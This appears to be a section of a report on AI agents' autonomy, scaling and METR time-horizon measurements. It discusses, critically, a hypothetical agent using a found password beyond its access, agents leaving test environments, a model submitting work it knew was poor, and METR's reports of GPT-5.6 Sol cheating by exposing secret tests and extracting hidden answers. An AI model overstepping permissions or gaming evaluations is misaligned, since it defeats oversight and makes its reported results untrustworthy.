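People still make most of the decisions about direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by the agent. Users who seemed expert in the task delegated more per prompt, typically 12 actions compared with five for novices. The analysis left out sessions that ran without a user present, which probably include the most autonomous work.

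### Conditions for true autonomy

An agent can be free of supervision simply because nobody is watching it. What matters for the next leap is whether a person could hand over a long task, leave, and reasonably expect it to be done properly. An agent that deserved this kind of trust would meet five conditions:

1. It plans its own steps. Given a goal, it works out what to do and in what order, and changes the plan when something unexpected happens.
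2. It notices and repairs its errors. Chen and colleagues describe agents that forget an earlier decision, drift away from the goal or declare a half-finished job done. Someone who has to watch for these failures is still supervising.
3. It knows when to ask. It stops if an instruction is ambiguous or a decision belongs to the user, and otherwise carries on.
4. It stays within its authority. It uses only the access and powers it has been given, even when others would help it finish.
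5. It keeps what it learns. Decisions, results and failed attempts remain available until the task is over. A stricter version would also require continual learning, a lasting improvement from one task to the next.

An agent can meet these conditions to different degrees, and may meet them for programming but not for legal work. The third condition also separates true autonomy from Feng and colleagues' observer level, where the user cannot give input. If a question comes up that only the user can answer, an agent at that level has to guess.

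### Hard cases

A script that backs up a company's files every night may run for years without help. Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on the user's role, would put it at the top, although they reserve the word "agent" for systems that contain an AI model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would put it near the bottom because it performs a single automated task. It is not autonomous by the five conditions, since a programmer planned every step and it cannot deal with a fault nobody anticipated. Measures of independence can miss the difference between running without help and being able to plan or handle unexpected faults. In Anthropic's February study, Claude gave average autonomy scores of 8.0 out of 10 to routine system health checks and 7.6 to automatic meeting reminders, although a simple script could do much of that work.

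A week-long task that someone checks every hour is harder to classify. If the person checks 168 times and changes nothing, the agent has done the work alone. If the work would have gone wrong without hourly corrections, the agent has done a series of one-hour tasks, and the person has kept the overall task on course. One way to tell is to repeat the task with fewer checks and see whether the result gets worse, much as in an assisted evaluation.

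A real project from August 2026 comes close to this case. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days translating the theorem's proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The finished proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon, but they wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal.

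Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the project's timeline, gives good evidence that the agents planned and corrected their work. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in the reasoning of another, which checked the objection and dropped its approach. On the fourth day, an agent found that a step marked as taking days depended on a result expected to take months. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Lean made errors much easier to catch than they would be in most work, because it automatically rejected any faulty proof.

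The agents carried out the 11-day run largely on their own, but people had found and fixed a weakness in their memory beforehand. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved them to a platform that kept a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies. This also supports the agents-first view that a better scaffold can extend what a model can finish.

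An agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour problems may run for weeks, but it has not completed a thousand-hour task. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem. In a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, each repair to a complex system may reveal another fault that only someone who remembers the previous repairs can understand. The Fermat project also had thousands of pieces that agents could work on in parallel, but the pieces had to fit together into one argument. An agent working through unrelated problems can forget each one before starting the next, so its success is weak evidence that it keeps what it learns.

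Finally, suppose a company asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent has no access to the database. It finds a colleague's password in an old file, logs in and delivers a correct report. It has planned, overcome an obstacle and needed no help, so it would get full marks on a test that checked only the result. The observer level of Feng and colleagues also doesn't settle whether the agent should have used the password, because an agent at that level is supposed to find its own way around obstacles. In 2026 some agents left their test environments, and Hof (2026) reported in *More agents go rogue* that AI companies were not slowing down.

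For work that people want to delegate, staying within one's authority is part of being able to work alone. Philosophers sometimes understand autonomy as freedom from external constraints, and by that definition the agent with the stolen password could be called more autonomous, because it has escaped one. Respect for permissions would then be a matter of safety rather than autonomy. But the company would now have to restrict the agent's access and check how it obtained each result, which brings back the supervision that autonomy was supposed to remove.

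## How far agents are a product of scaling

A company can give an agent more freedom by changing a setting, but that doesn't make the agent able to use the freedom well. If most of that ability comes from putting more computation into language models, the models-first view is right about what has driven progress so far. If much of it comes from better scaffolds, teams of agents or a new kind of training, agents are more of a separate development.

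### Five things developers can scale

People often use "scaling" to mean making models bigger, which is the oldest form of scaling. A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. A bigger model trained on more text learns more knowledge and more patterns of reasoning, and tends to make fewer mistakes at each step of a task. The returns diminish, because reducing the prediction error by the same proportion again requires multiplying size and data again.

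Developers scale up reinforcement learning by giving the model more tasks and more attempts at them. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes this process for an agent that searches the web. In each round, the model makes eight attempts at each of 32 questions, and another model judges the answers. Training compares the eight attempts at each question and makes the better ones more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is little to compare. The team therefore kept only about 2,000 questions, which an earlier version of the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A stronger model needs harder questions, so a shortage of suitable tasks can limit this kind of scaling, as can a shortage of chips.

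Large increases in reinforcement learning have not produced sudden leaps. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that laboratories had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, but there were no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending, because a laboratory that can easily multiply a small budget by ten can increase a large budget only about as fast as its total resources grow. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*,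 which draws on reporting by The Information.

Developers and users can also let a finished model think for longer. The model can draw on each step it has written when producing the next, so it can store intermediate results, check them and try another approach. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar games at several levels of reasoning effort. In one of its two sets of results, the model scored 17.5 per cent at the low setting and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. The cost of the run fell from $38,166 to $26,098, perhaps because the model chose better moves and so needed fewer. But more reasoning did not always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. In the other set it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, so extra thinking could add little.

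A fourth option is to train on longer episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In a short episode, the model gets a question and produces an answer. In a long one, it might run dozens of searches, read the pages, write some code and revise its plan before the outcome is scored. The Shanghai team explains that this helps agents because a wrong early tool call may cause visible trouble only many turns later, and an agent that stops too soon may produce a fluent answer to an unfinished task. Training on isolated steps would miss both faults. However, long episodes take a lot of compute, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of a hundred actions caused a failure. For tool-use tasks, the team partly addressed the scoring problem by ranking failed attempts according to how much of the task they had completed.

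Finally, developers can run more agents on the same task. The agents may work separately and pool their answers, share the work under a coordinating agent, or criticise each other's results. This can save time and catch errors, but the agents spend part of their effort communicating.

Developers pay most of the cost of reinforcement learning and long episodes when they train the model. Users pay for thinking time and extra agents each time they give the system a task. A bigger model generally costs more to train and to run.

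### What working in steps adds

Researchers can estimate how much a model gains from working in steps by making it answer without them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes such a test from September 2026 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). The researchers told the model to give its final answer immediately, without planning or checking, on 37 benchmarks of mathematics, puzzles, programming and other skills. They estimated its 50 per cent time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics problems alone.

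The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about long tasks. The researchers found the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates at different task lengths. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection contains few long tasks, so the curve hardly fell. On the short-answer results alone, the horizon was 2.5 hours, with a margin of error from 13 minutes to beyond the range of the tests. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Changing the number and length of the imaginary tasks moved it between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

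A reader of the post asked what evidence supported the assumption of total failure. The researchers replied that GPT-6 Astra already did badly on some much shorter problems, such as KenKen number puzzles, of which it solved only 15 per cent. But its abilities were very uneven, with a horizon of 15 seconds for those puzzles and 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A model with that profile might fail most two-hour tasks and still manage a few, so the range of 15 to 40 minutes is best taken as a rough guess.

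With written reasoning and tools, the same model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to the report by The Information that Faisal cites. If a working week is 40 hours, that is 60 to 160 times as long as the estimate for immediate answers. The weights are identical, so extra training cannot explain the gap. Much of it must come from thinking and acting in steps, because a model can't debug a program in one immediate answer. This does not mean that steps make the model 60 to 160 times as capable.

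Time horizons from different collections of tasks are hard to compare. The test without written reasoning used exam questions and puzzles, while METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it has found different horizons in different fields. METR's human times also come mostly from skilled contractors who did not already know the project. Timing people on their own familiar code would give shorter human times, and so shorter horizons, for the same tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so trends within one collection are more reliable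 than comparisons between two.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two horizons lies in the harder part of the scale, so the ratio between them may understate how much steps contribute. The two horizons also come from different types of task, which could make the ratio too high or too low.

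Models' ability to answer without reasoning steps has also been growing quickly. Using data up to April 2026, the original benchmark collection's researchers predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra probably passed that mark about five months later. Adding meaningless text to its prompt, the numbers from 1 to 500, raised its score on competition mathematics from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent. This suggests that some of the benefit of longer reasoning comes from the extra computation, regardless of the words.

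### Model versus scaffold

An agent needs some kind of loop, but it may not need an elaborate one. METR (2026) tested this in February with two models, comparing ReAct and Triframe with Claude Code and Codex. ReAct and Triframe are general-purpose scaffolds that METR used to develop its time-horizon measurements. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Before each action, Triframe prompts one copy of the model for strategic advice, several others to propose actions, and more to rate the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and these scaffolds include much longer instructions and to-do lists.

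Neither Claude Code nor Codex, the two commercial products, did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples with both running Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent.

Some of the reasons appear in the logs. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task it had a limited number of queries, and several times it wasted most of them on a script that did not print the results. METR points out that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, checking the work as it goes along. A scaffold designed for that use may have no advantage when the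 agent works alone.

METR also checked whether Claude Code's token budget was too small. Raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens (words or parts of words) barely changed the preliminary time horizon. However, METR's adaptations of the two products were still rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better, though the tester doubted that it would more than double the horizon. In the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one participant maintains that OpenAI's models generally do better in Codex than elsewhere, but the discussion also acknowledges METR's contrary result. Both models in the comparison are also now several generations old.

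The result is good evidence that a better scaffold alone would not have transformed those models on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general, because all four were competent designs. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so matching the scaffold to the model may still help. Scaffolds may also matter more on larger projects. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of their work until people gave them a shared map of it, and few of METR's tasks would require an agent to remember as much.

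### Training a small model on long tasks

Scaffolds made little difference in METR's test, but training might matter more. The Shanghai team set out to show that training on long episodes could substitute for size. The team started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model, Agents-A1, has 35 billion parameters, and the team compared it with models that it lists as having over a trillion.

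The training had three stages:

1. The model imitated about 100,000 records of successful work in research, programming, science and other fields. They averaged 45,000 tokens each and included the tool calls and results as well as the answers.
2. The team trained separate specialist models for particular fields. The search specialist learned from reinforcement learning with up to 300 tool calls per attempt. The science specialist learned only by imitation, from long written solutions and then from solutions that used tools.
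3. The specialists taught a single student model. The student attempted each task itself, and the specialist for that field showed what it would probably have written at each point along the student's path.

In the third stage, known as on-policy distillation, training reduces the quantity

Σ p(u) log(p(u) / q(u)),

where the sum runs over the specialist's most likely next tokens u, p(u) is the probability the student gives to each token, and q(u) is the specialist's. Both sets of probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The quantity is zero when student and specialist agree. Because the student produces the text, it gets corrections in situations to which its own mistakes have led. Ordinary imitation shows it only the situations that a more capable model got into.

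After the first stage, the model was better at searching, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had fallen from 47.4 to 41.6. The team attributes the drop to a conflict between long private reasoning and the shorter thinking that suits an agent making many tool calls. The last stage, distillation, brought the score back up to 47.6.

The results below are percentages or benchmark scores out of 100.

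| Benchmark | Starting model | Agents-A1 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 (difficult web searches) | 41.4 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 61.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 70.2 | 80.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 2.5 | 40.0 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
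| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 52.2 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2 | 43.9 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 72.7 |

The gains over the starting model are large, but the claim to match trillion-parameter models needs qualification. Agents-A1 beat all three of its large rivals on five of the 16 benchmarks. On three of those five, all science tests, Agents-A1 could use tools and the rivals could not. The team explained that its tool set-up might have harmed models that had not trained with it, and it considered the rivals' standard results a demanding comparison. But the difference makes it impossible to tell how much of the lead comes from training and how much from having a search engine and a calculator. The fourth win was on IFBench, which tests single responses and has little to do with long tasks. The fifth was on SEAL-0, where Agents-A1 led DeepSeek's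 model by 1.4 points.

Agents-A1 was weakest on long tasks. MLE-Bench-Lite gives an agent up to 12 hours to build a machine-learning system for each of 22 competitions and counts how often it would have won a medal. Agents-A1 would have won far fewer medals than the larger models. The team attributes this to the difficulty of keeping a stable goal, remembering past decisions and not repeating failed experiments. But in an example the team chose, a competition to detect whale calls, Agents-A1 worked productively for 12 hours and reached gold-medal level.

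Size also contributed indirectly, because stronger models produced many of the records that Agents-A1 imitated and so passed on some of what they had gained from scaling. The team also didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of shorter material, which would have isolated the effect of length. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* therefore shows that a small model can acquire much better agent skills through training, with the help of stronger models, but not that long episodes can replace size.

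### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, is the most thorough test of adding agents. Its revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate among themselves. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct communication between agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a matched computation budget.

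| Type of task | Single agent's success | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's result, so the best result in finance was a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3 per cent.

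Finance suited teams because the work divides easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on earlier ones. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials to the grid and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

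Communication costs also grow faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of reasoning turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for its own work. The formula comes from averages over different kinds of team, so its predictions for larger teams are uncertain.

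A coordinator helped contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, measured by the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

The study also gives a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because little room remains for improvement. In the two benchmarks added for the revision, the rule matched 15 of 16 cases. On the office tasks, however, a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The statistical evidence for the rule is also fairly weak. With only six benchmarks, the interaction between a single agent's score and the number of agents was no longer significant under stricter tests.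 Two of the benchmarks used 20 tasks per combination, which left margins of error of about 20 percentage points.

The results are a limited guide to long projects because the tasks were short, with a single agent taking about seven turns on average, and the budgets were fixed. In practice, a company might pay for ten times the computation to finish a project in a tenth of the time. The Fermat project, in which dozens of agents worked in parallel, fits the finding that teams do well when the work divides into parts. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in other studies, gains have also leveled off or reversed as teams grew, which researchers attribute to redundant outputs, too little diversity and coordination overhead. Enlarging a team, unlike enlarging a model, therefore improves results only for some kinds of work.

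### Are agents just scaled language models?

One argument that agents are a product of scaling is that every decision an agent makes comes from its model. AutoGPT's loop failed with GPT-4 in 2023, while METR's ReAct, which is about as simple, works well with later models. The loop changed little, so better models must explain most of the progress. Those models improved through more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which are all forms of scaling. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models generally did better, both as single agents and in teams. If this argument is right, there is no separate agent technology to compare with scaling, so it is a mistake to ask which is the bigger shift.

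The reply is that training on long interaction changes what a model learns from. Pretraining uses text that people wrote, and people seldom write down every failed search or broken test on the way to a result. The Shanghai team had to build systems that record each action, its result and whether it passed an automatic check. The team also kept failed attempts so that the model could learn from recoveries. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect such experience to become more important than human data.

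There is also some evidence that models with greater general ability are not always better agents. Across the nine models in Kim and colleagues' study, scores on a general intelligence index had a correlation of only 0.45 with average success as a single agent (1 would be a perfect correlation). Nine models are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that a developer who focused only on the general index could end up with a mediocre agent.

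Part of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. If it includes any use of extra computation, then long-episode training is scaling, and there is no contrast between the two. But if it means larger pretraining runs, agents owe a good deal to something else. The narrower meaning is more useful for a question about method because it shows what developers had to learn. Under that meaning, the case that agents are more than a product of scaling is stronger, though only modestly. Long-episode training is a new stage added to a pretrained network, and the algorithm behind Agents-A1's search training came from earlier work on mathematical reasoning.

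The argument for scaling is stronger on capability. Better models have brought large and repeated gains, whereas changing the scaffold made no detectable difference in METR's comparison and adding agents helped only on some tasks. The argument for agents is stronger on effects, because people can hand over a long project only to a system that can act, observe the results and continue. But although anyone has been able to build such a system since 2023, these systems did little useful work until the models improved.

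## How long a task agents can complete

Better models made the agent loop useful. The best-known measure of how useful it has become is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) presented the measure and explains that length seemed worth measuring because agents often had trouble stringing many actions together, even when they had the knowledge and skill for each step.

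Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that sets out the method, that models reach the top of each new ordinary benchmark sooner than the last, which makes it hard to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025. The time a person needs for a task can be used to measure both models, because some tasks take a second and others take a month.

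### From a task to a number

The researchers began with 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks take eight hours each. Software scores every result.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the file of computer commands from a list of four file names |
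| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a 30-fold gain, by writing custom code for graphics chips |

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to work as quickly as possible. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. The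 researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

On the two collections of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so it would be wrong to compare an agent's 50 per cent success rate with a perfect human record.

Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR combines a model with a scaffold, tries it on a small practice set, and then runs it on the main collection until it finishes each task or reaches a limit on time or tokens. Kwa and colleagues made about eight attempts per task, and METR now makes six. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and on tasks with a graded score, success means reaching a threshold that represents human performance. Software and human reviewers also check the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks down or tasks need repair.

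Finally, the researchers fit a curve to the successes and failures. Its formula can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of k. The fit gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variations on one problem do not dominate the result.

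### GPT-5 as an example

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR first estimated its time horizon as 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length.

1. Putting p = 0.8, t = 25 and h = 137 into the formula gives 0.8 = 1 / (1 + (25/137)^k), so (25/137)^k = 0.25.
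2. Taking logarithms gives k = ln 0.25 / ln(25/137) = −1.386 / −1.701, or about 0.8.
3. With h and k known, the formula gives a chance of success for any length of task, and a length for any chance of success.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| Half a minute | 99% |

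Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a user has to choose much shorter tasks to gain a little reliability. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent means choosing tasks about a fifth as long. This is typical: Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. Raising the rate from 80 to 99 per cent means cutting task length by a further factor of about fifty.

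The last row is an extrapolation, because METR does not measure a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at almost the same rate. In the original paper, their doubling times were 207 and 204 days respectively.

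The half-minute figure also depends on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, describes the S-shaped curve as convenient but not based on a theory of how problems are solved. An alternative curve, in which the success rate falls exponentially with the time a human needs, ranked the models in much the same way and gave similar horizons. But the two curves can differ a lot at the extremes. An exponential curve with the same 50 per cent point would put GPT-5's 99 per cent horizon at about two minutes instead of half a minute.

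### What a horizon does and does not mean

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can run. According to METR, agents usually finish sooner than a person would because they take fewer actions, often write their code in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish the agents' own times, which vary with the company running the model and the exact set-up. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem ran for 11 days, but their horizon can't be inferred from that alone, because faster chips would have shortened the run without changing the horizon.

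The 50 per cent success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across METR's data. When one model attempted one task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened about 60 per cent of the time. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, but a user who learns which kinds of task an agent can do may get much better than even odds.

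The comparison is with skilled people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much that matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon might correspond to tasks that take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

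METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over all jobs, because it describes what a newcomer can do in that time, covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and leaves out the dealings with other people that most jobs involve. Despite this, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes, people who share METR's chart often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

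### Results up to early 2026

On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in just over six years. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240. The newest models were already somewhat above the long-run trend.

To see what had improved, the researchers read through 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by the reasoning model o1. Twelve of GPT-4's failures involved repeating an action that didn't work, the same fault that had stalled AutoGPT, compared with only two of o1's. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because o1 could do more of the easy tasks and so failed on harder ones. Still, it suggests that the later model was better at recovering from mistakes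 as well as at reasoning and writing code. If so, some of the skill that people had hoped to build into the loop came with the model instead, which bears on whether agents are a separate development.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision of its task collection, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The models themselves had not changed, so these shifts show how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

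| Model | Release | 50% horizon on the revised tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, so its later figures for those models may differ. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. She did not take that estimate literally, because its interval was so wide, and relied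 instead on a count of the tasks the model solved. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the collection estimated at more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

### The chart runs out of tasks

By spring 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's test tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. That model was the last point on the old chart. METR had not published time horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

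When METR began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes would reward the wrong skill, but counting them all as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to do the work properly.

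METR also came to rely on other evidence. In September, it described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results software can check. METR (2026) based this mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR can use such evidence to rank two models, but not to place them on a chart going back to GPT-2.

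### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its time horizon chart on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old collection. The exponential trend continued on verifiable tasks, but the models did less well on tasks that call for judgment.

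Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the update, or roughly 110 days. This falls between the figures METR found in January, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new results also agree with the old ones on task length. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra was in use. The Information reported a similar figure for that model, a working week of about 40 hours.

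Progress on verifiable tasks was therefore very fast in 2026, but it shows no clear break from the trend of the previous two years. The estimates are too uncertain to rule one out, since the February figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If the models-first view is right, we would expect a steady trend. Coding agents went from occasional help to everyday tools during this period, while the time horizon grew at roughly the same pace throughout.

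The pace is much faster than METR's original forecast assumed. Kwa and colleagues extended their long-run trend and gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for agents completing tasks of 167 working hours, about a month. They said the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring that date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, they would pass 167 hours in the spring of 2027. Cotra's January guess of 24 hours was too low. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, she expected 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks somewhat high.

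### Few long tasks, and few measured times

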